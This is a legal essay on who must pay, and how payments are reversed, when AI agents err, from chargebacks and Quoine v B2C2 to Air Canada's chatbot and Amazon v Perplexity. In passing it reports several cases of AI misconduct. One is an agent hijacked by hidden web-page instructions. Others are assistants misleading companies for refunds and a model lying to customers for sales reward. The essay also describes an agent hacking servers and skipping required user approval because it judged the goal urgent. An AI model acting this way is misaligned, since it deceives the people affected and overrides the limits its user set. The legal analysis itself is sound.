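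In an ordinary case of overspending, it may not matter much whether the agent is only a tool or the company behind it made the transfer. The consumer pays either way, because she either made the transfer herself or gave the company her access details. The result should be different if a criminal takes over the agent with hidden instructions on a web page, because she never gave the criminal those details.

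She might instead call the payment an error. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) notes that the errors banks must correct include an "incorrect" transfer, though this most naturally covers a bank sending the wrong amount rather than an agent ordering it. Her case is stronger if the bank deployed the agent. Under the official commentary (*12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*), consumers are not liable for erroneous transfers by a bank's employees, and a court could extend that to the bank's software.

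Britain requires banks to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money. The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would require providers of purchasing agents to let consumers choose whether to confirm all, some or none of an agent's purchases. That choice would give a bank or merchant much clearer evidence of what the consumer had agreed to.

### Fake clicks

Advertising platforms reverse payments in bulk. An advertiser pays Google for each click on its advertisement, and Google passes a share to the publisher, who owns the website where the advertisement appeared. A dishonest publisher can use bots to click on the advertisements on its own site, and AI agents that browse like people will make such clicks harder to spot.

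Google filters out many fake clicks before charging for them. When it discovers others later, it can credit the advertiser and deduct the publisher's share from the publisher's earnings. If 1,000 fake clicks cost an advertiser $1,000, of which the publisher's share was $680, Google would credit the advertiser $1,000, deduct $680 from the publisher and give up its own $320.

Google can withhold a publisher's earnings without suing or even knowing who the publisher really is, because it pays late. Its AdSense programme pays for each month's clicks around the 21st to the 26th of the following month, so Google holds the money for roughly three to eight weeks. If Google has already paid, it can deduct the money from the publisher's later earnings. A marketplace for AI sales agents could protect its customers in the same way by holding payments to sellers until most complaints have arrived.

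### Cancelled trades

Stock exchanges can cancel trades made at prices so far from the market that they must be errors. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Automated orders hit a market with few buyers, and some shares sold for a cent. More than 20,000 trades were at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry regulator FINRA agreed to cancel them.

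The 60% threshold was arbitrary. If a share had been trading at $40, the exchanges cancelled a sale at $15.50 but let a sale at $16.50 stand. Many traders complained that they could not have predicted where the line would fall, so the exchanges adopted fixed thresholds later that year. In ordinary conditions, a trade in a share worth more than $50 could be cancelled if its price was 3% or more away from the reference price. The threshold was 5% for shares between $25 and $50, and 10% for cheaper ones. A trader normally had 30 minutes to request a review, and either side could appeal the decision. Regulators also introduced price bands, which now prevent most such trades.

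These rules don't help someone whose agent buys the wrong share at a correct price. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compared the terms of five US platforms that offer trading agents to retail customers, including Robinhood and Coinbase. All five put the risk of a bad trade on the customer.

### Quoine v B2C2

Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange had no such rules but reversed trades anyway. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal held that this breached its contract with B2C2.

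Quoine made about 98% of the market-making trades on its own exchange, meaning it posted most of the standing offers that customers traded against. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped posting orders, and over the next six days customers used up most of the remaining ones.

By the night of 19 April, the few remaining orders made two customers who had borrowed ether, a trading firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, look unable to repay. Quoine's system automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price it could find, which came from B2C2. B2C2's program had too little price data, so it fell back on an asking price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 sold 309 ether in 13 trades and received 3,092 bitcoin, compared with about 12 at the market rate. Pulsar's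 account, which had held about 13.5 bitcoin, was overdrawn by thousands of bitcoin.

At 6.15 the next morning Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who had written the program, emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took the bitcoin back.

Four of the five judges held that this was a breach of contract. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible", and the court applied this to Quoine as well as to its customers. Quoine had also posted a risk statement on its website warning that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". Quoine could not rely on this statement because it had not told customers that it was changing their contract, and the document read like a summary of risks. The majority added that the clause would not have helped anyway, because it covered prices that the system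 had calculated wrongly, and both sides' orders had gone through as programmed.

Quoine's other main argument was mistake. Under Singapore law, one side's mistake about a basic term makes a contract void if the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set the contract aside if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. But no human on either side knew about these trades when they happened. The majority reasoned that because both programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. It therefore asked whether Boonen, when he chose the price of 10 bitcoin, knew that only a mistaken trader would accept it and meant to take advantage of that.

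The trial judge had found that he did not. Boonen wanted the program to keep running if the order book emptied, and to protect B2C2 if a trade went through in those conditions. The majority accepted this, but said a court can also consider knowledge acquired later, if the programmer or the person running the program discovers the other side's mistake before the contract forms and leaves the program running to exploit it. Boonen found out after the trades, so his email did not help Quoine.

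The majority doubted that there was a relevant mistake. The two customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange was working, but they had not misunderstood a term of the contract. Since the contracts were valid, B2C2's gain was not unjust enrichment. B2C2 did not get the bitcoin itself back, though. The trial judge had refused to order its return because the price of bitcoin had risen so much, and left damages for a later hearing.

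Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, and B2C2's own email showed the answer. The majority objected that people who choose to trade by software accept what the software does within its settings, and should not be able to undo a trade because it turned out badly. Lord Mance's test suits AI agents better because it does not depend on a programmer having chosen the price, though the majority's concern for certainty is reasonable. The majority's test is for deterministic programs, so a future court is free to adopt a different test for agents.

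Quoine could have avoided most of this with a clear cancellation rule and an email telling customers about it.

### Statutes on automated errors

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute whose section 10 partly covers automated mistakes. It applies when a human makes an error while dealing with somebody else's "electronic agent", a term broad enough to cover an ordinary checkout page. She can undo the transaction if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must promptly report it, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The seller cannot remove this right by contract.

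So if a customer types 11 instead of 1 to a shop's sales agent and it charges her card at once, she can cancel the order. If her own agent orders 11 when she asked for 1, the rule doesn't clearly help her, because it covers only errors made by the individual. Section 10 leaves such cases to the general law of mistake.

Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) sets out the demanding American test for undoing a contract because of one party's mistake. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and materially hurt the mistaken party, who must not bear the risk of it. It must also be true that either the other side knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A seller will argue that anyone who lets an agent shop unsupervised accepts the risk of its errors. An order for 11 refrigerators from a one-bedroom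 flat might still give the seller reason to know of the mistake.

Businesses can use another part of section 10. If two companies agree on a procedure for catching errors and only one follows it, that company can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it. For example, two firms whose agents trade with each other could agree that any order above ten times the usual size needs a confirmation code.

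The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a template for national legislation by the UN's trade law commission, covers unexpected actions by agents. Unless the parties agree otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system. But the other party may not rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. This rule is closer to Lord Mance's approach than to the majority's. It would probably cover the 11 refrigerators. Quoine would be harder, because B2C2 recognised the error only the next morning and a court would have to decide whether that was soon enough. The model law has no force in a country until its legislature adopts it.

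### Blockchains

Payments that an agent makes in cryptocurrency usually have none of these protections. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a protocol from Coinbase that lets an agent pay a website in stablecoins, which are tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar. These payments are instant and there are no chargebacks. The companies that issue stablecoins can often freeze them, but they mostly do so at the request of courts or governments, and consumers have no standard way to request a freeze.

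The people who run a blockchain have sometimes intervened after very large thefts. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as code on the Ethereum blockchain, and drained about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50m. The fund's code prevented the attacker from moving the ether for about four weeks. In that time, Ethereum's developers wrote a hard fork, a change to the blockchain's rules that computers running the old version reject. On 20 July the fork moved the ether to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. Some users objected that nobody should rewrite the ledger and kept using the old version, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

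Sui's validators, the operators who process that blockchain's transactions, acted faster in May 2025 after an attacker took about $220m from Cetus, an exchange on Sui. The attacker moved about $60m to Ethereum before the validators froze about $160m by refusing to process transactions from the attacker's addresses. A week later, they voted by a large majority for an upgrade that transferred the frozen tokens without the attacker's signature.

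Validators won't reverse a payment for a tourist whose agent paid the wrong hotel. The DAO's four-week lock is a more useful model because a delay can protect small payments too. In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that researchers have proposed something similar to escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the agent has done the job properly.

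### The $250,000 tip

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet containing $50,000. ForkLog reports that he asked it to turn this into $1m. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and sent a supply of it to the agent's wallet. On 22 February a user on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, a cryptocurrency, for an uncle who he said had caught tetanus from a lobster.

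The agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent about 52.4 million, its entire holding, according to Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*. They were worth about $250,000 on paper, but so few people were buying that the recipient could reportedly sell them for only about $40,000. Other accounts give different figures. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the tokens at $441,000, and ForkLog reports that the agent later wrote that it had meant to send $4.

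No bank or exchange could reverse the transfer. Pash, as the wallet's owner, could sue, and he has a reasonable claim. The tokens were a gift, so there is no contract to justify the recipient's gain, as there was in Quoine. American law allows people to recover gifts they made by mistake, but it puts the risk on someone who goes ahead despite a recognised uncertainty. The recipient would argue that Pash did so by letting an AI agent control a wallet, and might cite his instruction to the agent to "make no mistakes". But carelessness alone does not defeat the claim, and an error of three decimal places looks more like carelessness than a deliberate risk. The agent's log would be the best evidence of how much the agent was trying to send.

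If the recipient still has the tokens, he should return all but the intended tip. Courts have made similar orders for cryptocurrency. In *Copytrack v Wall* (2018), a company sent an investor about C$400,000 of ether instead of its own, much cheaper tokens. The ether then passed to third parties, and a court in British Columbia allowed the company to trace and recover it.

Spending the money reduces what the recipient owes only in some circumstances. Suppose he sold the tokens for $40,000, paid off $10,000 of debt, spent $15,000 on a holiday he would not otherwise have taken, and kept $15,000. If he honestly believed the gift was real, the defence of change of position covers the holiday but not the debt, which he had to pay anyway. He would owe $25,000, less the intended tip. If he knew about the mistake before he booked the holiday, he would also owe the $15,000 he spent on it.

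The recipient would find it hard to prove he honestly believed the money was his. He had asked for a few hundred dollars' worth of cryptocurrency and received a thousand times the intended tip, and the agent soon posted about its error. An Australian case shows that someone in his position could also lose what he buys with the money. In 2021 the exchange Crypto.com meant to refund a customer A$100 but sent her A$10.5m. It did not notice for seven months, by which time some of the money had been spent on a house, and a court ordered the house to be sold.

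Pash would also need to find the recipient, who may be known only by a username and a wallet address. Suing over $40,000 might cost more than it recovered.

A recipient who was owed the money is in a stronger position to keep it. In 2020 Citibank intended to send lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon about $8m in interest, but accidentally repaid almost $900m of their loans. Some lenders kept about $500m. A trial judge allowed this, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2022, because the loans were not yet due and the lenders had reason to suspect an error. If an agent paid a genuine invoice on its due date against its user's wishes, the user would have much less chance than Citibank of getting the money back.

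### How reversals go wrong

Reversing one transaction can harm somebody who has relied on it. In the flash crash, a trader might have bought a $40 share for $10 and resold it minutes later for $35. The exchanges would cancel the purchase because its price was 75% below the earlier one, but they would not cancel the sale. The trader would have to buy another share for $40 to deliver it for $35, and would lose $5. Similarly, a merchant loses both the goods and the money when a customer keeps the goods and wins a chargeback. Each dispute typically costs a British merchant another £15 to £40.

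People also make false claims, and agents could make many more of them. The assistants that Vals AI tested were willing to mislead or pester companies for a train refund, and an agent that behaved the same way could dispute every card payment its user regretted. Fraudsters could also exploit agents that give refunds. A fraudster might pay a hotel's booking agent $2,000 with a stolen card, say that he overpaid by $1,500, and ask for that amount back by bank transfer. When the real cardholder disputes the payment, the hotel loses the $2,000 as well as the $1,500. An agent should send refunds only to the card or account that made the payment.

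The platform that reverses a payment often also judges the appeal. AdSense's terms give publishers 30 days to dispute a payment, but Google decides what it owes them based on its own accounting. A publisher may not know who made the fake clicks, since a rival can send bots to the publisher's site to get it banned. In *Free Range Content v. Google*, publishers complained that Google had closed their accounts and kept their earnings, and Google settled for $11m in 2018.

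Holding disputed money for a short time would limit the damage from a false claim. If a platform freezes a payment for ten days while both sides send evidence, an honest recipient waits ten days. If it instead pays the claimant immediately and later finds the claim was false, it has to recover money that the claimant may have already spent.

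## Deciding who must pay: user, deployer, developer or whoever holds the money

Banks and platforms reverse payments by taking money from whoever has it, often before anyone knows who was at fault. If that fails, the victim can claim restitution from whoever holds the gain, even if they did nothing wrong, and compensation from whoever is responsible for the harm, even if they gained nothing.

Often the answer to both questions is the same company. The phone company from the first section is an exception if the model's developer was at fault. Suppose the phone company paid the developer $5,000, tested its sales agent sensibly, and told the agent never to misstate which plans were available. Suppose also that the developer had seen the model lie to customers when rewarded for sales, and said nothing.

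The phone company still has to return the $1.2m that customers overpaid, because it got that money through false statements. The customers have no good claim to the developer's $5,000, which was payment for a service. But to recover their $150,000 in bank fees they need a defendant who was at fault, and the developer is the obvious target. The phone company also has a claim against the developer for the $200,000 it spent providing a plan that customers had not really chosen. In total, the developer could owe $350,000 on a $5,000 sale.

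The user can also be the one holding the money, as he would have been in the case of the £350 train refund. He would have to return it even if he never saw the assistant's false excuse, and the assistant's provider would hold only its subscription fee.

Restitution is usually the easier claim, since the victim only has to trace the money and show why the recipient can't keep it. To get compensation, the victim needs legal grounds to claim from someone who no longer has the money or never had it.

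### Air Canada's chatbot

The simplest case is a company whose own agent misled a customer. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could book at the normal price and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. According to the page it linked to, the airline did not give this discount after travel. Moffatt took the flight and applied for the reduced fare, but Air Canada refused his claim.

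Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online. The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It awarded him C$650.88 for the overpaid fare, plus interest and fees.

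The tribunal decided the claim on negligent misrepresentation, which is a tort (a civil wrong other than a breach of contract), though lawyers often cite the case as one about contracts. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and it saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. The decision doesn't bind any other court. The tribunal also didn't have to separate the airline's gain from Moffatt's loss, because the airline held the money Moffatt had lost.

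When an AI agent makes the bargain itself, the nearest body of rules is agency law, under which one person, the agent, can commit another, the principal. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of someone who is sent to post a document and spends $150 despite a $100 limit. A human agent who exceeds his authority owes the extra $50. Software can't pay it, so the cost falls on the user, the courier or the company that supplied the agent, and agency law has no rule for choosing among them. The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it. On that view, the courier keeps the $150 and the user has to seek the $50 from the supplier.

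Agency law also protects a counterparty who doesn't know whom the agent represents, by making the agent personally liable for the contract. A seller who deals with an anonymous AI agent can't hold the agent liable in this way, so Riedl and Desai want AI agents to disclose whom they act for.

### Treating the agent as an employee

Employers pay for the wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case for applying the same rule to a company that deploys an agent. A company that would have been liable for a human doing the job should not escape liability by replacing the human with software.

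The rule can matter a great deal when a jury divides fault by percentages. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the 64% total put the employer above the 60% threshold at which Pennsylvania makes one defendant liable for the whole loss. A court that treated an AI agent as an employee would add the agent's share to the deployer's in the same way.

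The employer analogy is hard to apply to software because an employer is liable for an employee's wrong, and it is unclear what it means for software to be careless. A court could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been liable. That test works well for a sales agent that lies, but less well for one that fails in a way no human would. The analogy also fits companies better than consumers. A person who uses a shopping agent for an evening looks less like an employer than like a customer of a removal firm, who does not normally pay when the movers dent a neighbour's car. On that comparison, the agent's provider would pay for the harm.

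### When everybody was careful

When no employer is liable, a victim usually has to prove negligence: that the defendant owed her a duty of care and fell short of it, and that this failure caused a reasonably foreseeable kind of loss. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is the most detailed attempt to apply these rules to agents. IMDA gathered more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives between March and May 2026, and the resulting paper works through an invented case.

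Alice uses a general-purpose assistant sold by Company Y. She tells it to ask her before buying anything, opening sensitive data or taking any other high-impact action. She then asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. Her personal details are in a document hosted by a cloud company, Z, whose service is down for maintenance, so the agent breaks into Z's servers to get them. The break-in causes Z more downtime and accidentally makes other people's documents public, which leads to identity theft. The agent's written reasoning shows that it recognised the action as high-impact, but went ahead without asking because it concluded that Alice was asleep and the class might fill up.

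The case against Alice looks fairly weak. The group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user", and doubted that such a user should have to watch a general-purpose agent all the time. The browser controls worked properly, which helps the company that supplied them. Y and the model's developer had more opportunity to prevent the break-in, through training, testing for illegal behaviour and better approval controls. But Singapore's courts require a close enough relationship between the defendant and the victim, and some members worried that a duty to Z and its customers would amount to a duty to the whole world.

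They also disagreed about foreseeability. Legally, what matters is generally whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. A company that deploys a trading agent can foresee financial losses, so it may be liable even if the agent causes them by stealing, which the company had not imagined. Some members argued that hacking was a wild escalation for an assistant that books classes. Others replied that everyone knows agents act unpredictably. Their argument is stronger now because the break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents have come to light since the group met, and a provider would find it hard to call another break-in unforeseeable.

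Most of the group concluded that contract and negligence law could deal with many cases, though proving a claim would be slow and expensive. The group left open who should pay when all the companies took reasonable precautions and the agent still did something nobody expected. It also left open whether the test in *Quoine v B2C2*, which depends on what the programmer knew, can apply to software as unpredictable as an agent.

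Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, would settle the first of those questions in the victim's favour. One version the group discussed would make one company pay the victim at once and let it recover shares from the others later. Critics said strict liability would treat careful and careless companies alike and encourage users to be reckless. Possible compromises were to cap the amount or to limit strict liability to high-risk uses. The group recommended none of these.

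Victims in the United States face a further obstacle, because American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss between strangers. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court rejected claims from businesses that lost income when a gas leak emptied their neighbourhood, because the leak had not damaged their property or injured them. PocketOS's car rental customers would face the same objection if they sued Cursor or Anthropic. They have contracts with PocketOS, so they would probably have to start with a claim against it.

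### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Makers of defective goods often have to compensate victims without proof of fault, on the theory that they can insure against injuries and spread the cost among their customers. The EU has extended this rule to software, including AI systems. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An agent already on sale by then stays under the 1985 rules unless its maker changes it substantially.

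The directive covers three kinds of damage, and only individuals can claim:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes

Financial losses that follow from this damage also count, such as wages lost after an injury. Purely financial losses do not count, nor does a breach of privacy on its own.

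Most of the harm described so far therefore falls outside the directive. The phone company's customers lost only money. PocketOS is a company, and its data was for work. The people whose documents Alice's agent exposed suffered a breach of privacy and then a financial loss. The directive would help a family whose agent deleted its photographs, and could make the maker pay for recovering them, but the family would have no claim under it if the agent sent their savings to a stranger.

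For losses that do qualify, the directive makes proof easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The European Commission proposed similar help for negligence claims over AI, which could have covered financial losses, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. According to Nguyen and colleagues, no American state has enacted strict liability for AI products.

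### Amazon v. Perplexity

Developers can be liable under either negligence or product liability law. For at least one kind of claim, however, a US appeals court decision of August 2026 supports holding the user liable instead.

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. A customer logged in to Amazon can ask the Assistant to find and buy a product. The Assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which work out what to click and send back instructions. The customer's browser carries out the instructions, so Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's.

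Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic so that Amazon could identify and block it. Amazon also says the two companies had agreed to pause AI shopping in 2024, and that Perplexity broke the agreement by disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, as reported in Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

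In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The federal act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. In March 2026 the trial judge granted an injunction against Perplexity, holding that the Assistant needed Amazon's permission to enter customers' accounts, even if the customers had given theirs.

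The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, overturned the injunction on 4 August. The judges reasoned that "whoever" means a person and that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it was the customer who accessed Amazon. The same court had held a company liable in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), but there the company's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution, because the act creates criminal as well as civil liability. The Californian claim failed for the same reason.

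The ruling is narrow. It concerned a temporary order, and the case has gone back to the trial court. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). They explicitly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. They also said Amazon could still enforce its terms of service against users.

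The result might change for a more independent agent. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the company could be responsible if it had more control over the agent or if its servers communicated directly with the website. Many agents already run on the provider's machines and not in the user's browser. If a customer tells such an agent to keep her cupboards stocked and it logs in to shops every week, the provider's servers contact the shops and she makes few of the decisions. In the Anthropic break-ins there was no customer, and only the party running the tests directed the models.

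The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported Amazon's request for a rehearing. In its brief, which MLex summarised in *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), the group complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for it. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision because companies often use the act to threaten people who make useful tools.

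The ruling makes sense as a limit on a criminal law, but it would be a poor guide to who should pay compensation. Perplexity chose how the Assistant identified itself, and most customers have never heard of the label that Amazon wanted. If courts applied the same reasoning to tort, the company with the most control would escape liability and its customers would be left to face it. Contract claims can be expensive for defendants. LinkedIn lost its hacking claim against the data company hiQ in the same appeals court, but then won $500,000 for breach of its user agreement. Amazon would presumably hesitate to sue its own shoppers, so in practice nobody might pay.

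### How mock jurors divide the blame

In many American cases, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and those percentages determine who pays. Jurors can't assign any fault to an AI system, but some want to. In a November 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues tested where that blame goes.

Researchers recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four invented cases. The cases involved a fake kidnapping using a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of business data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company running the AI system, the person using it and the system itself. The researchers then explained that the system was not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again among the other three. They left out a separate developer because they expected developers and deployers to settle their shares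 by contract.

About a third of the participants (69 of 190, after a comprehension check) blamed the AI system in at least one case. When they had to move that blame, they gave some of it to the user, the victim or both in 71 of 97 judgments, rather than all of it to the company running the system.

That 73% is a high count because it assumes that the company should have taken all of the AI's share of the blame. Some jurors instead scaled up everyone's share in proportion. The user or the victim got more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). For the manuscript leak, one juror had assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. On a $100,000 loss, the victim would bear $25,000 instead of $10,000, and the company would bear $30,000 instead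 of $40,000.

These are small numbers from people reading short descriptions on their own, while real jurors hear lawyers and argue with each other. But the finding gives defendants a reason to describe an agent as acting by itself, and gives victims a reason to ask the judge to instruct jurors that the agent's conduct counts as its deployer's, as an employee's would count as the employer's.

### Sharing the bill

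When several parties are at fault, states differ on how much the victim can collect from each. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from any of them. The defendant that paid can then claim the others' shares from them, which is called contribution.

The difference between several liability and joint and several liability matters most when a defendant goes bankrupt. Suppose a jury puts 70% of the fault for the $150,000 in bank fees on the phone company and 30% on the developer, and the phone company fails. Under several liability, the customers get $45,000 from the developer. Under joint and several liability, the developer pays all $150,000 and is left with a $105,000 claim against a bankrupt company. Some states apply joint liability only to a defendant whose share of the fault is above a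 threshold, such as half, in which case the developer would owe $45,000.

A third method divides the unpaid share among everyone else at fault, including the victim where that applies. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, an Arizona court divided an insolvent party's 50% share of the fault between two others in proportion to their own shares, which rose from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users that were careless with generative AI. The victim would then lose nothing when jurors shift blame from a rich company to a poor user, as long as they still assign some blame to the company. The rule would not help when jurors shift blame to the victim, which was the only shift in 23 of the 97 judgments.

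One objection is that jurors who know the rule might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. The last stage of the experiment tested this by teaching participants various liability rules and showing them the money at stake as they entered their percentages. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed a threshold that changed who would pay, compared with 3 of 131 in a control group. Across all the rules, findings that favoured the victim rose by about four percentage points. This effect was too small to justify rejecting the proposal, but a slightly careless company would still resent paying for a reckless one.

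The EU's directive already allows joint and several liability for the losses it covers. A 2026 Colorado law on automated decisions instead divides liability for discrimination between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

A company that compensates victims can ask others who caused the loss to contribute, but this doesn't apply to gains it returns. A phone company that refunds $1.2m is giving customers back their own money, so it has no reason to ask the developer to share that cost. The company and the developer may both have caused the bank fees, so they can share the cost of compensating customers for them.

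### Indemnity clauses

Companies that expect to be sued together often agree in advance how to split the liability. One may give the other an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other's liability. The phone company's contract with the developer determines which of them ultimately pays, but it can't reduce what the customers are owed, because they are not parties to it.

Business software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at the fees paid over the previous year. Under such a cap, a developer that received $5,000 would owe the phone company only $5,000, even if its model caused all $200,000 of the wasted costs. The customers could still sue the developer directly for their bank fees if a court accepted that it owed them a duty. If they sued only the phone company, it would pay them and could recover from the developer only up to the cap.

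Contract terms can also shift responsibility to the user. In the Singapore example, Company Y's terms make Alice responsible for everything the agent does, and the company warns her in them that it may act unexpectedly. IMDA reports the group's concern that if every company in the chain does this, the user will bear the whole risk while knowing the least about it. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act restricts such terms, and under the EU's directive a company cannot contract out of its liability to an injured person.

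An indemnity should not cover money the deployer had to give back. If the developer reimbursed the phone company's $1.2m refund, the phone company would end up with the full proceeds of the false message. A sensible clause would cover the bank fees, the wasted service costs and the expense of finding the customers. Companies can also use contracts to avoid disputes about fault. IMDA gives the example of a company whose agent buys supplies while staff review the purchases once a week. The company could agree with its suppliers that it may cancel any order within the week.

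### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run the model. If the phone company had used one of these models, the developer might have received no fee and so have nothing to return, and its licence would probably disclaim all liability. The developer also couldn't fix or withdraw the phone company's copy, whereas a developer that sells access over the internet can cut a customer off.

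A negligence claim is still possible if the developer released a model it knew was dangerous. But the deployer, or someone before it, may have retrained the model or removed its safeguards, and the developer will argue that this caused the harm. The EU's directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist's model would qualify, but a large company's may not if the company gives the weights away to attract customers to a paid service. A business that builds an exempt model into its own product remains liable as that product's manufacturer.

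For most victims, then, the deployer will be the only realistic defendant. That is reasonable, because the deployer chose a model that no provider takes responsibility for and saved the fee a responsible provider would have charged.

### Giving the agent a company of its own

All of these routes assume the victim can find the person behind an agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a homeowner who lets an assistant improve her internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, brings in cheaper models and consults an outside service. Three months later the FBI arrives because her network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. Some of the programs no longer exist, and the companies behind the rest all say their own programs behaved properly.

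They propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", run by AI systems and owned by identifiable humans. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate to have legal effect, so a counterparty could trace any valid transaction to an owner. They don't expect enough businesses to adopt this voluntarily, so they discuss legal mandates and a public registry.

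They also expect the company's assets to influence the agents. An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so if damages come out of the A-corp's account, the systems running it have a reason to avoid causing harm, whether or not they care about the law. This depends on agents planning far enough ahead to protect a budget, which seems more plausible for a long-running business agent than for one that exists for twenty minutes to fix a router.

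The main objection is limited liability. Shareholders normally lose only what they invested, so an owner could put a risky agent in a company with very little money, much as New York taxi owners did with their cabs. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), the owner of a cab that injured a man had spread his fleet across ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this alone did not make the owner personally liable.

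Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. That helps, but victims would again have to prove negligence. Requiring each A-corp to carry insurance or post a deposit would be a more direct solution.

Restitution partly solves the problem because it can reach gains that have passed to the owner. Suppose the phone company had put its sales agent in an A-corp with $50,000 and taken out the $1.0m profit as it came in. A court could order the phone company to give up the $1.0m because the money came from a wrong and the company gave nothing in return for it. With the A-corp's own $50,000, the customers would recover $1.05m of the $1.35m they lost. To recover the other $300,000, they would have to prove that the phone company itself was at fault.

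## Calculating the gain to be returned

In *American Master Lease v. Idanta* (2014), the California Court of Appeal described the usual American approach to calculating a gain that must be returned. The claimant only has to produce evidence for a reasonable approximation of the gain, and the defendant can then show that the true figure is lower. Any remaining doubt counts against the wrongdoer.

### The phone company's $1.0m

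The first step in calculating the gain is to define the wrong. The phone company's wrong was the false message that the cheap plan had ended, so only money that came from that message counts. If the same agent also sold 5,000 handsets honestly, the company keeps the profit on the handsets. Under a looser definition, such as "using an unsafe sales agent", the company would lose that profit too, and repayment would become punishment.

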